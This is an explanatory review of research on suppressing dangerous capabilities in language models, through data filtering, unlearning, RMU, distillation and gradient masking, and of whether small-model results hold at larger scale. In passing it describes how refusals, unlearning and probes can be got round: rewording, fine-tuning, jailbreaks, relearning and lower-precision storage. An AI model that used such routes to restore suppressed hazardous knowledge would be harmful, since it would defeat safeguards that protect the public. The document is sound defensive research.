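# Why results on suppressing a capability in a small model may not hold for a larger one

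## What it means to suppress a capability, and why small models are tested first

Capability suppression is any deliberate change to a language model, or to its training, that aims to make the model worse at a chosen task or body of knowledge. The usual targets are knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon and skill at breaking into computer systems. A language model learns these during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text. Developers then train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but refusal leaves the knowledge in place, and users can often get around it with a reworded request or a little further training. Suppression instead targets the capability itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists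 two forms of suppression among the safeguards open to developers. One is curating the training data, and the other is "unlearning", which means training a finished model further to make it lose knowledge. The report warns that filtering a huge dataset is expensive and lets errors through, and that current unlearning algorithms can fail under attack and can damage other abilities.

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from models far smaller than those the public uses, and researchers disagree about how it carries over to larger ones. Some expect capabilities to be harder to suppress in larger models, while others report that suppression gets stronger as models get larger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

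### The intervention effect

Measuring suppression takes two scores on the same test, one from the model with the intervention and one from the same model without it. The intervention effect is the difference between them:

effect = score of the untreated model − score of the treated model

The test covers the target domain, which is the knowledge or skill that the researchers want to suppress (papers also call it the "forget set"). A second test covers the retained capabilities, which are everything the model should keep (the "retain set"), and the effect there should be close to zero. The subtraction has to be reversed for tests where a higher number is worse, such as loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The treated model's residual capability is whatever it can still do in the target domain.

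A claim about two models therefore compares two differences, calculated from four scores. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports such scores for one unlearning method applied to two openly available models: Zephyr-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that are set during training), and Yi-34B, which has 34 billion. The paper introduces a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, on which random guessing scores 25%. MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, serves as a proxy for the retained capabilities. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the effects calculated from those percentages.

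| Test | Zephyr-7B, before and after | Effect | Yi-34B, before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 65.5 → 29.3 | 36.2 | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 18.0 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 16.6 |
| MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 1.5 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 3.9 |

The treatment lowers the larger model's biosecurity score by 9.2 points more than the smaller model's, but its cybersecurity score by 1.4 points less. The larger model still finishes with the higher score in both. Judged only by scores after treatment, the larger model seems harder to suppress, but judged only by the drop in biosecurity, it seems easier. Part of the difference arises because Yi-34B started 51.3 points above chance in biosecurity, compared with 40.5 for Zephyr-7B, so its score had further to fall. If a model starts near chance, its score can hardly fall at all, which is known as a floor effect. The two models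 also come from different developers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

A "larger" model can mean one with more parameters, more training computation, or higher measured capability, and these don't always increase together at the same rate. Yi-34B has nearly five times the parameters of Zephyr-7B, but before treatment it scored less than three points higher on cybersecurity. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and another with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. The second has less than twice the parameters of the first, but it took almost nine times the computation to train, by the usual rule of thumb that computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. Other experiments increase parameters and data together in a fixed proportion, so nobody can tell from the results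 which of the two caused a change.

### How the main methods work

In data filtering, developers remove material from the target domain before pretraining. A classifier, usually a small model that sorts text, flags what to remove. Most filtering removes whole documents, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens in two ways. Either the model still reads the flagged tokens but is not trained to predict them, or a placeholder replaces them. The first method keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn something about the flagged words from their context.

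Filtering the training data leaves no earlier model to compare against, so researchers have to train a second model on the unfiltered data to measure the effect. They can then express the result as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the target domain. If the filtered model took 100 units of compute and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text with one unit, the slowdown is 100.

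Gradient ascent is the simplest form of unlearning. Ordinary training nudges the weights so as to lower the loss; gradient ascent flips the sign on target-domain text, so that every step makes the model predict that text worse. Since this can easily spoil the rest of the model, researchers usually add an ordinary training term for text they want to keep. The combination, called gradient difference, minimises

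loss = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

where the two L terms are the losses on the two kinds of text. The number α is one way to set the intervention strength, meaning how hard the method pushes. A small α gives the attack on the target domain more weight, at greater risk to everything else. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, chose settings for their main results that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material.

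Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes RMU as training that pushes the activations at certain layers toward a random direction whenever the text belongs to the target domain. A second term in the training objective keeps activations on other text close to their original values. The method used for the table above, which Li and colleagues call CUT, is similar, but it finds its direction by subtracting the activations for "you are an expert" at some topic from those for "you are a novice".

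Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Lee and colleagues first suppress a capability by one of the methods just described, and then train a student model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the suppressed model's output probabilities. The student learns the teacher's behavior but mostly doesn't acquire the capability still hidden in the teacher. This takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning because it amounts to training a new model. In a variant that takes less compute, they damage the suppressed model's weights with random noise and then repair them by distillation. Adding more noise makes the suppression more robust but requires more compute.

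Steering alters a model's activations while it runs, by adding or removing a direction associated with the target domain. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses a related technique. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many separate features, and clamping a feature means holding it at a fixed value. Because steering doesn't change the weights, anyone with a copy of them can run the model without it.

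### Hiding a capability and removing it

A model that fails a test may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but no longer produce it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that the word "unlearning" has come to cover both. They would reserve it for a model that is indistinguishable from one retrained without the data, and they classify WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. Most papers on dangerous knowledge still use the word in the looser sense.

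Deeb and Roger give an exact criterion for removal. Suppose a model has learned a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed that fact if the resulting weights would not differ predictably had the true answer been the other year. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. This cannot be measured in practice for a real model, so they use a test instead. They split a set of unrelated facts into two groups, unlearn both, retrain the model on one group, and check whether it recovers the other. Retraining on the first group cannot teach the second, so any facts that return must still have been in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method they tried.

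Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary model until its outputs matched those of a model that had never seen the target domain, on target text as well as everything else. Judged by outputs, the suppression was close to perfect, but when they then trained both models on the target domain, the imitator relearned it much faster. Examining a model's internals can also fail to reveal remaining knowledge. Li and colleagues fitted simple classifiers, called linear probes, to the activations of their treated models, and the probes did barely better than chance. But Deeb and Roger point out that even when such probes fail on RMU models, a jailbreak, a prompt built to get round a safeguard, can still extract the knowledge.

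Researchers measure recovery cost, the amount of further training on target-domain data needed to restore a stated level of performance. This reflects a practical threat, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 6.9-billion-parameter model, pretrained on filtered data, that still resisted recovery of the suppressed capability after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

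Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline, because a given number of steps does not reveal whether the information was hidden or gone, and some methods work by making further training slow. Lee and colleagues answer part of the objection by comparing how quickly each suppressed model learns the target domain with how quickly a model that never saw it does. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) trains models of several sizes at different levels of filtering and measures the compute each needs for recovery. Comparisons across model sizes need a control of this kind because a larger model may learn any new subject faster. The compute it needs for recovery therefore means little without the figure for an equally large model that never knew the subject.

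### Why researchers start small

The most obvious reason to test small models first is money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback, and a careful study needs many of them. To compare filters of different strictness, Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained a 521-million-parameter model for each setting, which they could do on two graphics processors at a time. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes five main variants at both of its model sizes, but it includes ablations, which change one ingredient to see what it contributes, only at the smaller size.

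Access is another reason to test small models first. Gradient ascent and RMU require access to the weights, steering requires access to the activations, and filtering requires control of pretraining. A company that sells its strongest model through an online interface normally offers outsiders none of these. Testing small models is also safer, because a recovery test deliberately tries to restore the capability, and success harms no one if the model is weak and the subject is harmless.

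The test questions are also a substitute, because Li and colleagues did not want to publish a collection of weapons knowledge. The questions instead cover precursors to that knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. Li and colleagues checked them against 122 biosecurity questions withheld as too sensitive, and both models scored about the same on the two sets, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track dangerous knowledge, but weaker evidence that they track dangerous ability since, as the paper notes, a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon.

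Very small models are too weak even for the substitute capability. Rathi and Radford say that they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they suppressed medicine and tried to keep biology. Their smaller models did too poorly on medical exam questions for the scores to show any effect of filtering, so they used loss instead for every model except the largest, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues chose even simpler capabilities for their main experiments. Their language model, with 100 million parameters, had to lose Korean and keep English, and in a separate arithmetic experiment the model had to lose multiplication and division and keep addition and subtraction.

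Results from suppressing a harmless capability in a small model may not hold for larger models or for dangerous capabilities. If the harmless capability is easy to separate from the rest of what a model knows, a method may look more effective than it would on a dangerous one, whatever the model's size. Korean is easy to tell from English, for example, but offensive hacking shares most of its knowledge with defensive security. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit capabilities so closely intertwined, and Bengio and colleagues observe that filtering seems to work better on broad domains than on narrow behaviours.

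### What might carry over

If a method that works on a small model carries over to a larger one, it should at least change the score in the same direction. In the WMDP figures, the method lowers the larger model's score in both domains, but the size of the effect differs, at 36 points on one model and 45 on the other. Researchers who call two results qualitatively similar are claiming that they agree in direction or general pattern, not that the effects are the same size.

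A developer choosing between methods cares more about their ranking. Li and colleagues compared CUT with three other methods on the 7-billion-parameter model, and did not try those three on the larger model because they had done badly. That was a sensible way to save effort, but it assumes that the ranking would have stayed the same. The ranking can change even when every method still works, if the effect of one grows faster with model size than the effect of another. Rathi and Radford found that RMU loses its resistance to retraining faster than filtering does as models grow.

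None of these is enough to conclude that a model is safe enough to release. That depends on how much of the capability remains under attack, measured against some limit. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions formally. For every route and every form of attack tested, what remains of the target must stay below a declared limit, retained performance must stay above another, and unrelated changes must stay below a third. A growing effect does not guarantee that a model meets these conditions. Yi-34B lost more of its biosecurity knowledge than Zephyr-7B did but still ended with slightly more of it. A score a few points above chance on a multiple-choice test is not alarming in itself, but a more capable model may do more with the knowledge that remains. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn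 a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter misses, or from examples in a user's prompt. A model too weak to learn that way would pass the same test, so its result would not reveal the problem.

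## The view that larger models are harder to suppress

Researchers expect suppression to get harder as models grow, based on two independent arguments. The first is that larger models memorise more of their training text, so unlearning has more to remove. The second is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so the text that a data filter misses may be enough to teach them the capability.

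### More memorised, more to remove

The argument from memorisation starts with what happens in training. When models of different sizes train on the same text, the larger ones can reproduce more of it. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, measured this by teaching invented facts to four models from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models had 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far its wording overlapped with the correct answer, and fitted a power law to the scores:

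score = C × N^a

Here N is the number of parameters, C is a constant, and the exponent a sets how fast the score grows with size. The exponent was 0.269 when the questions had the same wording as in training and 0.111 when the researchers paraphrased them. The largest model has 14 times the parameters of the smallest, so these exponents imply that recall roughly doubled across the range for questions with the original wording and rose by about a third for paraphrased ones.

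The next step in the argument is that firmly held knowledge takes more effort to remove. A developer can push an unlearning method only until it starts to damage the capabilities meant to be kept, and any targeted knowledge left at that point stays in the model. Larger models are also usually trained on more text, so any given fact appears more often in their training data. A model that holds a fact firmly can often use it in several ways, such as answering a question, finishing a sentence or recognising a true statement. Unlearning may block one of these but leave another that an attacker can use.

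A larger model may have more knowledge to remove, but that doesn't mean the knowledge is harder to remove. The model might start with twice as much knowledge as a small one, lose the same fraction of it, and so keep twice as much. Anyone worried about misuse should care about how much remains, whatever the reason. But if the fraction removed stays constant across sizes, a test on a small model predicts the result for a larger one fairly well.

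### Why common facts survive unlearning

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether the number of times a model has seen a fact affects how well the model can unlearn that fact. They wrote 10,000 invented biographies, each giving details such as the person's birthday, university and employer, and used them to train four small models from scratch. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. About a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. The training data also included questions and answers about half of the people, which taught the models how to answer. For the other half, the models had to draw the answers from the biographies. By the end of training, they completed biographies almost perfectly and scored about 80% on questions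 they had never seen, with little difference between people who appeared often and those who appeared less often.

The researchers then unlearned one detail at a time, such as the employer, for either the common or the rare group. They used only questions and answers for this, not biographies, so they could check whether a model that stopped answering had also lost the fact. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent pushed question-answering scores below 20% for both groups. Yet the model could still fill in many of the employers when completing a biography, and it did so about 20 points better for the common people than for the rare ones. SimNPO, a method whose updates weaken as the unwanted answer becomes less likely, gave a similar pattern. Training the model to reply "I don't know" barely affected its knowledge of the facts, since biography completion never fell below 98% in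 either group.

Common facts were harder to unlearn at every size. The results of the two tests also diverged more as the models got larger. The larger models stopped answering the questions but kept more of the biographies, and Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure becomes more difficult as models grow. This is the best direct evidence for the view, but it depends on the biography test, because the question results alone showed no sign that the larger models were harder to suppress.

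The researchers used a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight of 20 on the retained text for the two smaller models, but a learning rate of 0.00008 and a weight of 25 for the two larger ones. Both changes make the intervention gentler, which could by itself leave more of the biographies intact. Choosing settings for each size is reasonable, since a learning rate that suits a small model can damage a larger one, but size and intervention strength therefore changed together. The cleaner comparisons are between the 20- and 50-million-parameter models, and between the 124- and 210-million-parameter models.

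Krishnan and colleagues also describe their finding more broadly, as a growing disagreement between tests based on probabilities and tests based on generated text. Their comparison across sizes doesn't quite support that description, because answering a question and completing a biography both require the model to generate text. They measured probabilities only on OLMo-7B, whose published pretraining data let them count how often real facts occur. For example, Beijing appears near China about 28 million times, and Oranjestad appears near Aruba about 44,000 times. For the same damage to retained capabilities, the common facts were again harder to unlearn. Even when the model stopped generating the common answers, it still judged them true when shown them, with scores that stayed at 99% or above.

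One model cannot show a trend with size. But OLMo-7B is more than 30 times larger than the largest of the GPT-2 models, so the effect of frequency, at least, is not limited to tiny models or invented people. If the effect applies to dangerous subjects too, the details of an obscure laboratory protocol should be easier to unlearn than the related textbook science.

### What three model sizes can show

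Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) state in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* that larger models retain unwanted information more strongly, which makes it harder to unlearn. Their method, PURGE, uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. To make a model forget Stephen King, for example, they compile a list of 50 names and terms associated with him. The model then writes several answers to each question about him. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains nothing on the list and 0 otherwise, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

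The main tests of PURGE, an unlearning method, used questions about famous people and Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. PURGE modestly lowered the model's scores, from 52% to 42% on direct questions and from 60% to 48% on prompts designed to extract the forgotten material. Further tests used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. After unlearning, the larger models scored higher on all three tests of knowledge about the forgotten people (filling in blanks, direct questions and adversarial prompts), while general abilities held steady at every size.

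Three model sizes are very few. Even if size made no difference, three scores would come out in ascending order by chance one time in six. The three tests aren't independent confirmations either, because they were run on the same models with questions about the same people. The largest model is only six times the size of the smallest, and three points are too few to show whether a rise is steady or about to level off.

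A bigger problem is that the conclusion rests on scores after unlearning. A 3-billion-parameter model very likely knew more about Stephen King than a 0.5-billion-parameter model did beforehand, so it could finish with a higher score even if it lost just as much. The paper's own theory makes the point neatly. Zaradoukas and colleagues derive a limit on how often forbidden terms appear after T rounds of training:

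p_T ≤ (1 − ηε)^T × p_0

In this formula, p_0 is the chance of a forbidden term before unlearning, p_T is the chance afterwards, η is the size of each training step, and ε caps how far one update can move the model. The formula does not include the number of parameters. If two models followed it exactly, both would lose the same proportion of their initial chance, so a model that started twice as likely to produce a forbidden term would also finish twice as likely. Real training won't follow an idealised bound that closely, but the rising scores on Qwen2.5 are what one would expect if larger models simply start with a higher chance of producing forbidden terms.

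The reward also checks only for words. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that PURGE may leave the knowledge in the model but make it hard to retrieve, so these scores can't show whether larger models retain more of what they appear to have lost.

### What a filter misses

The argument from sample efficiency applies to filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) explains why filters let some of the target domain through. Labeling an entire pretraining dataset accurately is too expensive, so developers rely on cheap classifiers. Harmful passages often appear inside harmless documents, and the same knowledge can be used for good or bad purposes. The paper cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its target, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and using it means discarding more than 8% of the training data. Catching the last 2% would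 mean discarding even more.

Filtering errors matter more for larger models for two reasons. Larger models usually train on larger datasets, so a filter with the same error rate misses more hazardous text. If a dataset contains a billion tokens of hazardous text, a filter that catches 98% leaves 20 million tokens; in a dataset ten times as large with the same mix, it leaves 200 million. Larger models also learn more from each example, including the hazardous passages that remain. A small model might therefore pass a safety test that a larger model trained on data from the same filter would fail.

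This view depends mainly on how much text it takes to teach a model a dangerous capability, and the evidence on that is indirect. Shilov and colleagues point to findings that even a small absolute amount of malicious text can influence a model's behaviour as models and datasets grow. But attackers write such text to have an effect, whereas the text a filter misses is left in by accident and may cover only fragments of a subject. A direct test would leave the same share of target-domain text in the training data of models of several sizes, and compare each with a model of the same size trained on perfectly filtered data.

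### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues try to make labelling mistakes matter less. Instead of removing the target domain from the data, they train on it but confine what the model learns to a small set of weights, which they delete afterwards. Researchers call this knowledge localisation. In their version, selective gradient masking, they reserve a few components in every layer for the target domain before training starts. What happens next depends on the label:

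- When the classifier is confident that a text belongs to the target domain, the whole model predicts it, but only the reserved weights change.
- When the classifier is confident that a text is safe, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- When the classifier is unsure, training proceeds as normal and any weight can change.

Once training ends, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The method's main advantage is how it handles target-domain text that the classifier missed. The reserved weights already do most of the predicting for that subject, so most of the learning from the missed text happens there too. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly such text updated each part of the network, and found that it mainly updated the reserved weights.

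Researchers tested masking on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target domain. They mixed a varying share of the Spanish text into the unlabelled stories. With ordinary filtering, the model began to learn Spanish as soon as a little got through, while with masking it learned Spanish much more slowly but had worse English than the filtered model. In a more realistic test, they used masking to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker would need 92 million tokens of biology text to restore that model to its untreated level, compared with 13 million after RMU and between 85 and 92 million after filtering. Masking required about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

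They also measured how much the missed Spanish text leaked into the weights that remain after deletion, using models from 8 to 64 million parameters. The leakage fell as the models grew. That is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't answer the paper's warning about larger models learning from mislabelled text under plain filtering, which has no reserved weights to absorb the mistakes. The models were also tiny, and Spanish, like Korean, is unusually easy to separate from English.

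Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes follow-up work on larger models by the company AE Studio and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their method adds new neurons to every layer, grouped into modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology module learns from it. They tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, deleting that module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering the training data did. The gap between the model with the module and the model without it widened with size.

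A widening gap between the full capability and what remains after suppression is good news, but the gap can widen even as the remaining capability grows, if the full capability grows faster. Anthropic adds that the experiments measured how well the models predict text, not what they can do with that ability, and that nobody has tried the method on a frontier model.

### Unlearning invented authors

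The most direct evidence against the memorisation argument comes from the same Qwen2.5 models that supplied its first step. Di Gennaro and colleagues had taught them facts from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about authors who don't exist. They then unlearned a tenth of the set and tried to keep the rest, using SimNPO and a method of their own called MASC. At each token of an answer that the model should forget, MASC compares the model's score for the correct token with its scores for the ten likeliest alternatives:

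margin = z(correct) − log Σ exp(z(alternative))

Here z is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Training lowers the margin wherever it is too high, and stops once the correct token no longer has the highest score at a large enough share of positions. A treated model still answers fluently, but when asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, it makes up a name instead of giving the correct one.

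After unlearning, the differences in recall between model sizes almost disappeared. The fitted exponent relating exact recall to size was 0.018 with MASC and −0.004 with SimNPO, compared with 0.269 before unlearning. For paraphrased recall, the exponents were −0.041 and 0.019. Size explains less than half of the variation in any of these scores, so they are best read as varying within a narrow range. The larger models started with more recall and ended with about the same amount as the smaller ones, so unlearning reduced their recall more. Retained utility rose by about half from the smallest model to the largest.

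This is weaker evidence against the memorisation argument than it first appears. MASC stops when the model reaches a set degree of suppression. If that threshold is the same at every size, the final scores will tend to match, and any extra difficulty would show up as more training steps. SimNPO has no such stopping rule, so its flat scores are better evidence. The rise in utility also needs careful interpretation, because larger models usually do better on such tests even before unlearning.

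There may also be a floor effect. A model can score fairly well on word overlap just by phrasing its answer the right way. When Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Llama-2 7B, only on the authors it was supposed to keep, it still scored about 0.40 on the authors it had never been trained on. The Qwen2.5 models scored around 0.38 or 0.39 on exact recall after unlearning. They may therefore all have dropped to the level of a model that never learned the facts, where the test can no longer show differences between them. Phrasing may also explain some of the earlier growth. Before any fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.425 on the original questions and the smallest model scored 0.198, even though the questions were about invented authors.

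Low scores also don't prove that the knowledge has gone. In a separate experiment, Di Gennaro and colleagues unlearned the Harry Potter books from a 7-billion-parameter model and then stored its weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. With SimNPO, the model's score for reproducing passages rose from 0 to 71 after this step, compared with almost 100 for the untreated model. With MASC, it stayed below 1. SimNPO, which gives the cleaner evidence across sizes, can therefore leave a great deal of text in the weights.

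### From invented facts to pretraining knowledge

Invented authors are useful because no model can have read about them in pretraining, so the researchers know exactly what they taught it. They can also make a control with little compute by fine-tuning another copy of the model without those facts. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the same control would require a second pretraining run. TOFU is therefore a reasonable test of whether size affects the removal of isolated facts that a model has only just learned. In the Qwen2.5 results, size seems to make little difference to what the model will say when asked.

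Pretraining knowledge is harder to unlearn than the TOFU facts. A model learns it from many sources in many wordings, sometimes seeing the same fact millions of times, whereas it learns the TOFU facts in a short period of training at the end. If common facts are harder to unlearn, as Krishnan and colleagues found, TOFU is close to the easiest case. The biographies in their study are a little closer to real pretraining knowledge, since the models learned them from scratch and in varied wording, but those models were very small and had learned about nothing else.

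The invented facts are also unconnected to anything else. General knowledge won't help a model work out where a fictional author was born, so once that fact is really gone, the model can't recover it by reasoning. A model that has lost one step of a virology procedure might be able to reconstruct it from the biology its developers kept, and a more capable model would presumably be better at this. Experiments on invented biographies can't detect this problem, however many model sizes they include.

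## The view that suppression grows stronger with scale

The evidence that suppression grows stronger with scale comes mostly from experiments that intervene during pretraining. Researchers train models of several sizes from scratch and compare a treated model with an untreated one at each size. In the experiments below, the gap between the two widens as the models grow. For example, Shilov and colleagues found that selective gradient masking had less leakage in larger models, but the largest effects come from filtering and from a method that adds unlearning steps to pretraining.

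### Filtering medical text at six sizes

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Larger models got proportionally more text, which is the usual way to reach the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. At each size, they trained one model on all the text and others on text with the medical content filtered out. One filter removed whole documents. The other two worked on individual tokens, one by masking them during training and the other by replacing them with a placeholder.

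About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but in the documents that the filter flagged, only about half the tokens were medical. Filtering whole documents therefore misses many short medical passages and removes a lot of harmless text. A model can still learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which learned basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

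Token filtering worked better than document filtering at every size, and both worked better as the models grew. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the compute slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold when a placeholder replaced the medical tokens. After filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores on other subjects stayed about the same. Their written answers were often nonsense. For example, one answer from a model trained with token masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism in adults.

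Rathi and Radford then measured recovery cost by training each model on medical papers until its loss matched that of the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, and token replacement took 13 times as many. Under every method, larger models needed less training to recover as a share of pretraining compute. By this measure filtering also weakens with scale, though more slowly than RMU, so the claim that it gets stronger depends on the slowdown.

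### Deriving the slowdown

When researchers plot loss against training compute on logarithmic axes, the points usually fall close to a straight line, which corresponds to a power law. Rathi and Radford found that on medical text the line was less steep for the filtered models than for the unfiltered ones. If C is the training compute, the two lines are

unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α)

filtered loss = b × C^(−β)

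where a and b are constants and β is smaller than α. Take a filtered model trained with compute C, and let C_u be the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. Then

a × C_u^(−α) = b × C^(−β)

C_u = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

The slowdown is C divided by C_u:

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

Because β is smaller than α, the exponent on C is positive, so the slowdown grows with compute. If the two exponents were equal, the slowdown would be the same at every size.

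Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.10 and β is 0.05. Training a filtered model with 100 times as much compute then makes the slowdown ten times larger. But C_u, the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well, also grows tenfold. The larger filtered model is therefore better at medicine than the smaller one, even though filtering has become ten times more effective as measured by the slowdown. Filtered models get better at medicine with scale whenever β is above zero, so the slowdown doesn't measure the absolute level of residual capability.

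Rathi and Radford increased parameters and data together, so compute rises roughly with the square of the parameter count. A model trained with 7,000 times less compute than their largest would therefore have about 22 million parameters. The filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model of that size, which has one eightieth of its parameters. For document filtering, the equivalent ordinary model has about 330 million parameters.

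The figure of 7,000 in that calculation seems to depend on extending the unfiltered line to sizes below those tested, because the smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters and the match for token replacement is smaller than that. The match for document filtering at the largest size falls well inside the tested range, so the lower figure of 30 is better supported.

The power laws also leave out irreducible loss, the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. If the unfiltered and filtered models approach the same floor, the formula still works for the part of the loss above it, with different exponents. But the floor makes the true curve on logarithmic axes steeper for small models and flatter for large ones, so a straight line extended to smaller models would put the matching model at too small a size and overstate the slowdown. Very close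 to the floor, a tiny difference in loss can also correspond to an enormous difference in compute. The direction of the trend may well still hold, but the exact multiple is less reliable.

### Filters that make mistakes

According to the sample-efficiency argument, a filter with a fixed error rate should work less well for larger models. In Rathi and Radford's main series, the same classifier filtered the training text for the smallest and largest models, and it disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. The largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as the smallest, so the amount of missed medical text must also have grown about 30-fold. The slowdown still increased, which is direct evidence against the argument, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters.

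Filtering became much less effective, however, when Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, and the first few errors did the most harm. They then tried compensating for a weak classifier by making it strict enough to remove nearly all the medical text, along with much of the other text. Models trained this way did worse on retained subjects. With enough compute, though, they came close to the best combination of poor medical prediction and good general prediction, because larger models could learn the retained subjects from the remaining text. Sample efficiency can therefore help the developer as well as the attacker, since a large model learns more from each medical passage the filter misses but is also harmed less by a filter strict enough to miss very few.

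The largest model in these extra experiments had 521 million parameters. The experiments also used random errors, while a real classifier tends to repeat the same kind of mistake. A filter that misses 5% of medical tokens at random leaves little coherent text, but one that misses an entire branch of medicine might leave enough to teach a model that branch.

### Suppression steps during pretraining

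In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) take documents that filtering would normally discard and use some of them as negative examples. They remove the most medical documents, which make up 20% of all tokens, and pretrain on the rest. Every 50 training steps, they insert one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical quarter of the removed data. In most of their models, the learning rate for that step is five times the ordinary one. The ordinary training between ascent steps protects the retained capabilities. The ascent steps add about 2% to the compute.

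They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. To measure how much training it took to recover the capability, they trained each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted the tokens it needed to match the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. They searched for the attacker's best learning rate in each case. The table gives each token count as a multiple of the count for document filtering alone at the same model size.

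| Parameters | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 |

As the models got larger, the advantage of the suppression steps grew nearly sevenfold, while that of RMU barely changed. However, the measured growth depends on the choice of denominator, and the settings changed at the largest size. A test on the smallest model would have ranked the methods correctly but missed most of the difference between them.

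The timing of the suppression seems to matter more than the training objective. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished model, using the same medical documents. Recovering the capability then took 1.06 times as much effort as after filtering alone, compared with 13.53 times when they spread the ascent steps through pretraining. If this holds up, we can infer little about one kind of suppression from evidence about the other. Unlearning after pretraining might work less well on larger models, as Krishnan and colleagues concluded from their invented biographies, even if suppression during pretraining works better on them.

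The damage also became more selective as models grew. The suppression steps added 0.52 to the smallest model's loss on biology questions, on top of the increase from filtering, but only 0.15 to the largest model's. The largest model used a weaker setting, which probably explains part of the final drop, but the added loss had already fallen to 0.30 at 521 million parameters under the original setting.

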